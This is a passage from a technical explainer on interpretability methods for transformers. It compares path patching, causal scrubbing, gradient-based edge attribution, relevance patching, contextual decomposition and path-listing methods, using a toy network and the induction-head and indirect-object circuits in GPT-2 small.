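Adding the path through f1 to the third hypothesis does not improve it, because f1 stays off unless it also receives the reference value from f0. When hypotheses score about the same, as they do here, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generally prefer the one with fewer paths.

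All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. Suppose three blocks compute the same function and a later block averages their results. If each block received a different counterfactual, the average could be a mixture that never occurs in normal use, whereas a single counterfactual gives an average that the network could produce on a real input. Reusing one input also saves computation, since the program can compute repeated parts of the tree once and store the results.

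The proportion explained can be negative if patching some paths moves the output further than replacing the whole input does. It can also be misleadingly high when the distance is a change in loss. If a model is usually confident and correct, running it on a different prompt while still scoring it on the original answer produces a very large loss, so even a poor hypothesis seems to explain almost everything by comparison. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the loss of a uniform guess as the baseline in such cases.

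### Why path effects do not add up

The two paths through f1 show how much a measurement depends on the state of the other paths. The table gives the change in y when we switch one or both of their inputs, starting either from the reference run or from the counterfactual run:

| Input switched | From the reference run, y = 1.8 | From the counterfactual run, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Path through f1 | −0.3 | 0 |
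| Path through f0 then f1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Both | −0.3 | +0.3 |

f1 needs both inputs to pass its threshold, so removing either one turns it off, and removing the other as well has no further effect. A researcher who switched one path at a time would conclude from the first column that the two paths contribute a total of 0.6, and from the second that they contribute nothing.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) measures this kind of discrepancy between two edges as an interaction, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their individual effects. Parallel edges can interact because they feed the same nonlinear function, as in the table. Edges in sequence can interact even in a linear network, because changing the later edge overwrites any change that reaches it from the earlier one. For example, if f1(z) = 0.4z, switching the edge from x to f0 lowers y by 0.7 and switching the edge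 from f0 to f1 lowers it by 0.2, but switching both lowers it by 0.7, not 0.9. The effects of whole paths in a linear network do add up exactly.

If we switch the paths one after another, their effects add up to the total, but each path's share depends on the order. Starting from the reference run, whichever path through f1 we switch first gets the entire 0.3, and the other gets zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over the possible orders and gives each path 0.15. Liu and colleagues use it as a standard of comparison and report that, in their small nonlinear network, it differs from the result of patching single paths in the full model. The Shapley value divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the result of any single experiment, since switching one of these paths in the running example changes y by either 0.3 or zero.

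Real transformers show the same dependence on direction. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared the two directions of activation patching. They prove that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

For f0, this is 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.3. The paper likens the residual stream to a recanting witness because the stream always carries information from earlier components around the one being patched. Researchers can still compute both effects in a network, but this bypass means the two can disagree.

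Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show that the size of the interaction can't exceed the product of the change in the component's output, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the rest of the model between the two states. Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the two ways of ranking heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt only swapped the names. The correlation was 0.509 with three unrelated names, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

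Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers whose weights are compiled from a program, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component and pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such models. A method could therefore perform well on these models and still give results that depend on direction on a trained model.

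### From one attention head to another

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 with a more specific procedure. They chose a sender, which was always an attention head, and a receiver, which was either the query, key or value input of later heads or the final residual stream. They then measured how much the sender affects the answer through that receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the altered prompt, and save all activations.
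2. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its value from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, inserting only the saved value at the receiver. Recompute everything after it and record the change in the logit difference.

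Freezing the other heads in the second step removes every route that reaches the receiver through another head. Routes through MLPs remain, so what Wang and colleagues call a direct effect can include effects that pass through several MLPs between the sender and the receiver. In the last step, nothing after the receiver is frozen, so later heads can respond to the change and even compensate for it.

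Whether to freeze the MLPs can change the result considerably. Suppose f0 in the running example is a head, f1 is an MLP, and the receiver is y. Wang and colleagues' procedure recomputes f1, so the effect of f0 is 0.8. If f1 were a head, the procedure would freeze it and the effect would be 0.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a narrower definition in which path patching replaces only what passes along a single edge. If each MLP is a separate node, the effect under that definition is 0.5 whether f1 is an MLP or a head. Two papers can therefore correctly report different direct effects for the same head.

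### Testing an explanation of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their version of path patching to test the standard account of induction heads, in which a previous-token head in the layer below marks each position with the token before it. In the text "I missed you so bad I missed you so", that mark lets an induction head at the second "so" attend to "bad" and copy it.

The model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They tested hypotheses on 100,000 texts outside the training data and measured the absolute change in the model's loss at every token. On their scale, 0% means a hypothesis does no better than the assumption that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it reproduces the original loss on every example.

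The initial hypothesis included only the routes in the standard account. The induction heads' queries depend on the current token directly, their values depend on the token to be copied directly, and their keys depend on earlier tokens through the previous-token head. This explained 28.2% of the effect. The researchers then added paths in three stages:

| Hypothesis | Main change | Proportion explained |
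|---|---|---|
| Initial | | 28.2% |
| Positional | Routes from the relevant tokens through all first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | Routes from up to three recent tokens into the queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Final | Routes from a possible token to copy into one induction head's keys | 73.5% |

The first change helped because many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. Such a head writes a transformed copy of the token there, and the induction heads can read that copy as well as the original embedding. Adding these routes raised the proportion explained from 64.1% to 86.2% for the values alone, and from 48.7% to 72.6% for the queries.

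The keys hardly improved at this stage, partly because the researchers had also removed the routes from tokens before the previous one. At least one other first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer phrase instead of a single token. For example, matching "missed you so" is better evidence that "bad" comes next than matching "so" alone. For the second change, the researchers therefore put the earlier tokens back in the keys and added recent tokens to the queries.

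To find what was still missing, the researchers marked the tokens where patching one of the induction heads raised or lowered the loss. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model was worse at predicting tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had appeared earlier. The researchers suggest that this head also does what they call parroting: it attends to tokens that tend to recur, such as names, regardless of what came before them, and raises the probability of predicting them again. This requires the head's keys to depend on the token it might copy, so the last change added the routes from that token to the keys.

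Results on narrower sets of tokens support this interpretation. The long hypothesis left about 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and about 54% on uncommon tokens that had appeared before. The rise to 73.5% would be weaker evidence for a second job without this comparison, because adding paths tends to raise the score, and a hypothesis that includes every path always scores 100%.

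The experiment also shows that path effects in a trained model need not be additive. Restricting only the values to their initial routes left 35.9% of the effect unexplained, compared with 51.3% for only the queries and 46.7% for only the keys. These sum to 134%, but restricting all three together left 71.8%. An induction head that reads from the wrong position can't give the right answer whatever its values contain, so damage to one input can make damage to another matter less.

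### How "Mary" reaches the answer

Wang and colleagues used sender-to-receiver patching to trace the Mary-and-John task backwards through GPT-2 small. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", information moves between positions as follows:

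| From | To | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "John" | "went" | Previous Token Heads | Mark "went" as the token after "John" |
| "went" | Second "John" | Induction Heads | Signal that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared |
| First "John" | Second "John" | Duplicate Token Heads | Signal the same thing by attending to the first "John" |
| Second "John" | Final "to" | S-Inhibition Heads | Steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
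| "Mary" | Final "to" | Name Mover Heads | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |

Two other classes of heads act at the final "to". Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are missing.

Only the last route in the table carries "Mary" to the answer. The others determine which name to avoid. Induction Heads usually help predict the next token, but here their output helps steer a later head's attention away from that name.

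The S-Inhibition Heads could steer attention by passing on the name "John" itself or by passing on where it appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with values from altered prompts. The logit difference in favour of "Mary" was 3.55 without any change. It fell to 1.77 when the name signal pointed to the wrong person, and to −0.99 when the position signal pointed to the wrong place. With both signals reversed it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A simple sum approximates all six combinations they tested:

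logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. The heads appear to pass on the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding text before the sentence hardly changed the result.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages and left the MLPs in place, the remaining heads preserved 87% of the logit difference. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer stops the model from doing the task, so the circuit describes how information moves between positions but not all the processing it undergoes.

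The circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, also repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

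Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found that the Duplicate Token Heads and Previous Token Heads in this circuit have almost no effect when restored one at a time in the counterfactual run. A signal about where "John" first appeared is of little use unless the heads that read it are also in the right state. One of the S-Inhibition Heads has a positive interaction with the rest of the model, which amplifies the head's effect. The interaction is negative for a Name Mover Head and for the backup heads, so removing one of them understates what it can contribute.

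They also found that the heads outside the circuit affect the logit difference. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with values from the three-name prompts lowered it by about 4.7, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When only the circuit's outputs are replaced, the other 118 heads must therefore push the answer further towards the wrong name. These results are consistent with the routes in the table, but they mean that a single score can't describe how much each head matters.

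### What a high score leaves open

A set of paths can reproduce a result without including every path that contributes to it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a majority vote among identical voters. With seven voters, any four would explain the outcome perfectly, although all seven take part. In their experiment on prompts about numbers, treating only 8 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as important recovered 98.0% of the effect, but this doesn't show that the other 136 heads contribute nothing.

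The Mary-and-John circuit has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues compared it with a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the Negative Name Mover Heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46, even though the smaller circuit omitted heads that the model uses. To test whether the larger circuit was complete, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two behaved similarly when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the larger circuit is incomplete.

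Averages can also hide errors. If patching raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the mean stays the same even though the logit difference changed on every prompt. Wang and colleagues' comparison of mean logit differences has this problem. The average unexplained effect avoids it by measuring the distance on each example before averaging.

Researchers sometimes want this kind of cancellation. Suppose they are studying how a model identifies the bigger of two animals, and they add matching prompts about which is smaller. A general preference for common animal names would help on one prompt and hurt on the other, so it would cancel out in the average, leaving only effects that depend on the animals' size.

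Any result also applies only to the kind of prompts the researchers tested. Two paths that cancel on those prompts may not cancel on others, and a finite sample can miss rare inputs on which an apparently unimportant path matters. For example, when Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary", the S-Inhibition Heads began to attend to the second "Mary" as well. This pattern can't occur in the original task, and the circuit doesn't cover it.

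Path patching also tests only where information flows, not what it represents. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, can test both. A causal-scrubbing hypothesis can state which inputs a component should treat as equivalent, and the test swaps the component's values between those inputs. Suppose we claim that f1 in the running example signals only whether its input is above 1.2. Its input is 1.5 at x = 1 and 1.35 at x = 0.9, so its outputs in the two cases should be interchangeable. But f1 outputs 0.3 at x = 1 and 0.15 at x = 0.9, and swapping the second value into the x = 1 run changes y from 1.8 to 1.65, so the claim is false.

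Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that involves no claims about equivalent inputs. Each test needs only two inputs, whereas causal scrubbing generally needs more, so path patching takes less compute.

Nobody could test every path. GPT-2 small has about 9.5 × 10^16 paths at a single token position, and testing each one once, at a thousand tests per second, would take about three million years. Testing combinations of paths would take far longer. Researchers instead work backwards through a few important components, as Wang and colleagues did, or use a program to choose which edges to test. *APP* (2025) proposes a faster version of path patching but still describes the search for circuits as computationally intensive.

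## Scoring every edge at once with gradients and decompositions

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Patching them one at a time takes one run of the model per edge for every pair of prompts, so researchers have looked for ways to score all the edges from a few runs. Some methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Others divide the output of a single recorded run among the components that produced it. Either kind of score can differ a lot from the result of patching the edge.

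### How one backward pass adds up every path

Along a single path, the derivative of the output is the product of the local derivatives of its steps. For the whole network, it is the sum of these products over all paths. In the running example at x = 1, f0 has a slope of 0.5, and f1 has a slope of 1 because its input is above the threshold. The direct path, the path through f0, the path through f1 and the path through both then give:

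dy/dx = 1 + 0.5 + 1 + (0.5 × 1) = 3

In a transformer the local derivatives are matrices, but the rule is the same.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds this sum without listing the paths. It starts at the output and works backwards. The output of f0 affects y directly with a slope of 1 and through f1 with a slope of 1, for a total of 2. Multiplying this total by f0's own slope gives 1, which covers both paths through f0. The edges from x to y and from x to f1 add 1 each, which makes 3. The algorithm handles each edge once, however many paths cross it, so one backward pass through GPT-2 small can sum over all 9.5 × 10^16 paths at a token position.

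The total does not show how much each path contributed. A derivative of 3 could come from four paths of 0.75 each, or from one path of 1,000 and another of −997. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) shows how to recover some of the missing information in the same amount of time as ordinary backpropagation. Backpropagation multiplies along each path and adds across paths, and replacing these operations with others produces different statistics. For example, taking the maximum instead of the sum gives the size of the largest product. Another replacement computes an entropy, which measures how widely the gradient is spread over the paths.

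### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, uses gradients to predict the result of activation patching. Let a be a component's output in the reference run and a′ its output in the counterfactual run, and let M(a) be the metric as a function of that output. Close to a, a straight line approximates M:

M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · (gradient of M at a)

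The second term on the right estimates the effect of the patch. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to edges, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge from u to v carries u's output into the sum that v reads, so patching the edge changes v's input by exactly the change in u's output:

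edge score = (u′ − u) · (gradient of M with respect to the input of v)

All edges out of u use the same difference and all edges into v use the same gradient, so three passes are enough to compute all 32,491 scores. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so this method takes about 8,000 times less compute than patching each edge. The reduction is even larger for small components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion nodes in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model if each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt is a separate node.

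The running example has six edges. The table compares the estimates at x = 1 with the result of switching each edge to its value at x = 0:

| Edge | Actual change in y | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| x → y | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| f0 → y | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| f1 → y | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| x → f0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| x → f1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| f0 → f1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The estimates are exact for the edges that end at y, because y is a plain sum. They are wrong for the other three because f1's slope is 1 only while its input is above 1.2, but the estimates assume the same slope below that point. The two paths through f1 get 1.0 and 0.5, so the four paths add up to 3.0, although the true change is 1.8. Taking the gradient at the counterfactual instead makes the total too low. At x = 0, f1 is off and its slope is zero, so both paths through it get zero and the total is 1.5.

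Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real edge patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27, where 1 would mean a perfect linear fit. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that the method overstates the importance of edges about twofold. The slope is weak evidence for this, because a correlation this low (about 0.52) would give nearly the same slope even if the two sets of scores had the same spread. Their study of individual edges is more convincing. When they moved one badly misjudged edge gradually towards its counterfactual value, the metric rose more and more slowly, so its initial slope overestimated the final change. The other outlying edges behaved the same way.

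Despite these errors, the method was good at recovering circuits that researchers had already found by hand. A score only has to rank an edge high enough for it to be selected for the circuit.

Some metrics, such as the KL divergence between the original and patched predictions, don't work with this method. KL divergence can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum on the reference run. The gradient there is zero, which gives every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics such as the logit difference.

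### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters for important components that attribution patching misses. Many of the missed components were queries and keys at heads with saturated attention, where almost all the weight is on one token.

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and the match score of the first is higher by 5. The first token gets 99.3% of the attention. If a patch to its key lowers its score by 10, its weight drops to 0.7%. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.0066, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 6.6 percentage points, when the actual drop is 98.7.

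To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. The straight-line approximation then applies only to what happens after the softmax. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. For MLP neurons, they score the output instead of the input, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate the neuron's own nonlinearity. This is why, in the running example, the edge from f1 to y has the right score but the edges into f1 do not.

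Gradient estimates can also miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, and self-repair makes such cancellation likely. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues' solution, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. In the example, blocking the layer that opposes the head leaves an estimate of 1. GradDrop averages the absolute values of these estimates, so the head no longer looks unimportant. In one test on Pythia-12B, the three neurons that benefited most had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios are consistent with direct and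 indirect effects cancelling. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

A component whose effects cancel exactly can still get a high GradDrop score, so the score doesn't estimate the effect of a patch. This matters little for the intended use, because researchers then patch the highest-scoring components and discard the false positives. Kramár and colleagues tested how many runs this procedure takes to find the most important components. They present no evidence on whether the scores match the sizes of the patching effects.

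They also developed a check for components that the scores miss. It patches random groups of low-scoring components and compares the average effect of groups that contain a given component with that of groups that don't. If the averages are close, the component probably has little effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on that effect. The check assumes that the effects within a group roughly add up.

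Attribution patching worked almost as well on two unrelated passages of text as on matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the linear approximation is more likely to fail.

### Averaging the gradient between two inputs

A gradient at one input can miss an effect that appears somewhere between that input and the counterfactual. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for scoring input tokens, average the gradient along a straight line between the two. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this with edge scores in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, run the model on each blend, and calculate:

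edge score = (u′ − u) · (average gradient at the input of v over the m blends)

They found that m = 5 is enough, so the method takes about five times as much compute as plain EAP. It also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

In the running example, the five blends are x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only x = 1 puts f1's input above its threshold of 1.2. At x = 0.8 the input is exactly 1.2, where we count the slope as zero. The average slope of f1 is therefore 0.2, so the path through f1 gets 0.2 and the path through f0 then f1 gets 0.1. The direct path gets 1 and the path through f0 gets 0.5, so the four scores add up to the correct total of 1.8, whereas plain gradients gave 3.0 or 1.5.

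The separate values still don't match the effect of switching either path alone, which is 0.3 or zero. This is because EAP-IG moves the whole input at once, while a patch moves one path and holds the rest still. If we moved only the edge from x to f1, the input of f1 would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and f1 would be on for the first 0.3 of that distance. The average gradient would give exactly 0.3. But this needs several runs for each edge, which takes more compute than patching it. Marks and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise that interpolates the outputs of components instead of the input embeddings. The compute it needs grows with the depth of the model, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as EAP-IG.

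Hanna and colleagues compared both kinds of edge score with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including the Mary-and-John task and the choice between "is" and "are". EAP-IG's correlation with patching was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. But EAP-IG did not consistently have smaller errors. EAP's ranking of all the edges agreed better with patching, and EAP-IG's ranking was generally better only among the top 50 or so.

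Those few edges can determine whether a circuit works. On the "is" or "are" task, EAP underrated an essential edge, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP. It also selected many heads that had no inputs in the circuit. After Hanna and colleagues removed such disconnected parts, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 or 200 edges.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge stored in language models, uses EAP-IG to find the subgraph responsible for a behaviour. The paper's formula for plain EAP multiplies the gradient by the activation itself rather than by the difference between two activations. Apart from the sign, this product estimates the effect of zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zero.

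### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, relevance patching, multiplies this coefficient by the difference between two activations. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique that passes the model's output backwards, with a rule for each type of layer that determines how much each input receives. Relevance patching takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

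Most of the rules amount to ordinary backpropagation with certain quantities held constant. For layer normalisation, the constant is the scaling factor. For the GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU that many transformers use, it is the factor by which the function multiplies its input. At an input of −0.75, the GELU's slope is almost zero, so plain gradients give almost no attribution to anything that feeds it. The relevance rule instead uses the multiplying factor, 0.23, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point.

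Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts with the names swapped, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. It improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had almost no correlation with activation patching (0.006), while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956.

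The rules don't correct every failure. For a ReLU, the straight line from zero has the same slope as the function itself, so in the running example relevance patching gives the paths through f1 the same 1.0 and 0.5 as plain gradients. The attention rule also holds the attention weights constant, so a head would get no credit for affecting the answer through a later head's queries, which is how the S-Inhibition Heads mostly work. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured correlations over many components and positions, and these can be high even if the method misses a few heads that steer attention.

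### Splitting activations into parts

Contextual decomposition avoids gradients altogether. It splits every activation into a relevant part, which comes from the component under study, and an irrelevant part, which comes from everything else. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, extended the method from older kinds of network to transformers. For a given head, the relevant part is usually the difference between its output and its average output over many prompts. The method then carries both parts forward through the model:

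1. A linear layer multiplies each part by its weights. If the layer also adds a constant, the method divides the constant between the parts in proportion to their sizes.
2. At a nonlinear step, the new relevant part is what the function would output given the relevant part alone. The rest of the actual output is irrelevant.
3. At an attention head, the relevant match score comes only from relevant queries multiplied by relevant keys. Products of a relevant and an irrelevant part count as irrelevant.

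The relevant and irrelevant parts always add up to the true activation, but how they split credit for interactions depends on the rules. To trace f0 in the running example, we take its output of 0.5 as relevant and the x = 1 that f1 receives directly as irrelevant. The threshold of f1 subtracts 1.2 from their sum. Because f0 supplies a third of the sum, we assign it a third of the subtraction, which leaves 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 as relevant and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 as irrelevant. If we instead applied f1 as a single function to 0.5 alone, f0 would get credit for none of f1's output of 0.3.

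The attention rule creates a similar problem for steering. If a head changes a later query but not the keys it is compared with, the rule counts the resulting change in attention as irrelevant.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, including Mary-and-John. Other researchers had already found circuits for these tasks by hand, largely through patching. Averaged over the tasks, the method scored a random head from the known circuit above a random head outside it 97% of the time. The method took seconds, while an automated search by patching took hours.

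They also tested the circuits directly by ablating all other heads. For two of the tasks, the circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits that contained up to about 60% of the model. The Mary-and-John circuit did this with only 0.4% of the nodes, where each node was one head at one position. Circuits found by hand were more faithful than automatically found circuits of the same size. The score between internal heads ignores sign, so it can't distinguish a head that supports a result from one that opposes it.

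### Tracing information back from the output

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) works backwards from the prediction, whereas contextual decomposition works forwards from a component. Its nodes are the residual stream states at each position and layer, and its edges are the heads, MLPs and residual connections that feed those states. It uses ALTI to score each edge by its share of the total contribution to the node it enters.

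The search starts at the final state above the last token. It keeps every incoming edge whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 4%, then repeats this at each node it reaches. In the running example, the residual connection contributes 1.5 to y and f1 contributes 0.3, so their shares are 83% and 17%. One step back, x supplies 67% of the 1.5 and f0 supplies 33%. A threshold of 20% would remove f1 and keep the rest.

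Because the threshold applies to one step at a time, passing it reveals little about the importance of a whole route. Ten consecutive edges with shares of 5% would all pass a threshold of 4%, although multiplying the shares gives about one in ten trillion. The method also treats attention weights as constants, so it doesn't measure steering. The shares don't depend on which token the researcher asks about, so the routes are the same whether the researcher wants to explain why the model favoured "Mary" or how it scored "John".

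On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, plus several others active on nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. The comparison took 5 seconds for 50 prompts, while an automated patching search took 8 minutes. The comparison shows that the sets of heads overlap, but it doesn't test whether an edge's share predicts the effect of patching it.

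Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the counterfactual. In their example, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The first study of this task used counterfactuals with a start year ending in "01". The routes for these prompts were nearly the same as for the original prompts, since the model still has to choose a larger number. When the start year ended in "00" instead, the heads that compare numbers became less important. A poor counterfactual can therefore hide a mechanism, but the example also shows that finding what is specific to a task requires comparing prompts, even with a method that can run on a single prompt.

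### Listing whole paths with signed sizes

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes Unpack, a method that lists complete paths from the output to the input tokens, each with a positive or negative size. Like information flow routes, it needs only one forward pass. It also includes steering.

The method starts with each component's direct effect on the logit of a chosen token, which is the component's credit. Unpack then passes the credit backwards in two stages:

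1. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head read from, or an MLP's credit among its neurons, according to how much each contributed to the output. An entry that pushed against the output gets negative credit.
2. It divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, these are the components that supplied its input. For a head, Unpack gives one third of the credit to the components behind the query, one third to those behind the key and one third to those behind the value.

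These steps repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings. In the running example, Unpack divides f1's credit of 0.3 in proportion to the 1 from x and the 0.5 from f0, so the four paths get 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. In the Mary-and-John task, one of the paths runs from the embedding of the second "John" through the first MLP to the value input of an S-Inhibition Head at the last position.

The equal thirds are a convention, so the size of a steering path relative to a content path partly reflects that assumption as well as the model. Dividing credit in proportion to each input's contribution also inflates the credit when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 1.00 and −0.99 sum to 0.01, so the two inputs would receive 100 and −99 times the original credit. Unpack prevents this by keeping the denominator above a set fraction of the sum of the contributions' absolute values,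 which reduces the shares to about 0.63 and −0.62. With this limit, the credit of all the paths no longer adds up exactly to the logit, but without it, the token scores did no better than chance in a small test.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein checked the method against interventions in three ways. They first removed one component's output from the input to all later attention layers or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between this drop in prediction quality and Unpack's score for the connection was 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. They chose five components per layer to cover the range of scores, which makes the order easier to predict than for a random selection. The test also covers the total strength of a component's connections, not its paths.

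They checked the routes against Wang and colleagues' circuit by starting Unpack at a head in the circuit and ranking the earlier heads that feed it. The S-Inhibition Heads ranked first among the inputs to the Name Mover Heads' queries and appeared every time. Among the inputs to the same heads' keys, their median rank was 10, and they appeared only 48% of the time. This agrees with the path-patching result. The other two connections they tested had a median rank of 3 or better.

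These rankings leave out the heads in the first layer, which get a lot of credit on every prompt. With those heads included, the S-Inhibition Heads drop to third place. Chen, Plaat and van Stein therefore repeated the analysis on prompts with three different names. The heads from the circuit's early and middle layers appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of first-layer heads hardly changed. The first layer seems to provide something the model needs for any text. Unpack counts this as a contribution, but a comparison between two similar prompts would cancel it out.

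The third check tested scores for whole tokens, which are sums over all the paths from a token. The researchers set the embeddings to zero one after another, from the highest score to the lowest or in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the predicted token's probability. The area was 0.085 for Unpack, 0.084 for information flow routes and −0.001 for random scores. The two methods did almost equally well, even though only Unpack's scores have signs and depend on the predicted token.

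None of these checks compares the size of an end-to-end path with the effect of patching that path. Because the number of paths grows so quickly with depth, Unpack has to drop small contributions when it lists paths, and it can miss weak paths in deep models. The token totals don't have this limitation.

### Sensitivity, shares and replacement effects

Integrated gradients, contextual decomposition and Unpack all give 0.2 and 0.1 to the two paths through f1. The agreement looks like confirmation, but it comes from the choice of x = 0 as the counterfactual. A counterfactual of x = 0.9, which keeps f1 on, separates the methods:

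| Method | Paths through f1, counterfactual x = 0 | Paths through f1, counterfactual x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x = 1 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.05 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.01 |
| Unpack | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Patching one path at x = 1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.05 |

A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change. It predicts the effect of a replacement only if the slope stays the same up to the new value, as it does between x = 1 and x = 0.9. Integrated gradients divide the total change in the output among the paths. They match patching in the second column because f1 is linear over that range, but not in the first, where the paths interact.

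Unpack divides the output of a single run, so the counterfactual doesn't affect it. The same is true of information flow routes. Contextual decomposition also divides a recorded activation, but it needs a baseline to decide which part is relevant. With a baseline of 0.9, most of the small relevant part goes towards f1's threshold, and the method assigns f0 only a fifth of its actual effect through f1.

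## Attribution graphs: adding up all paths between learned features

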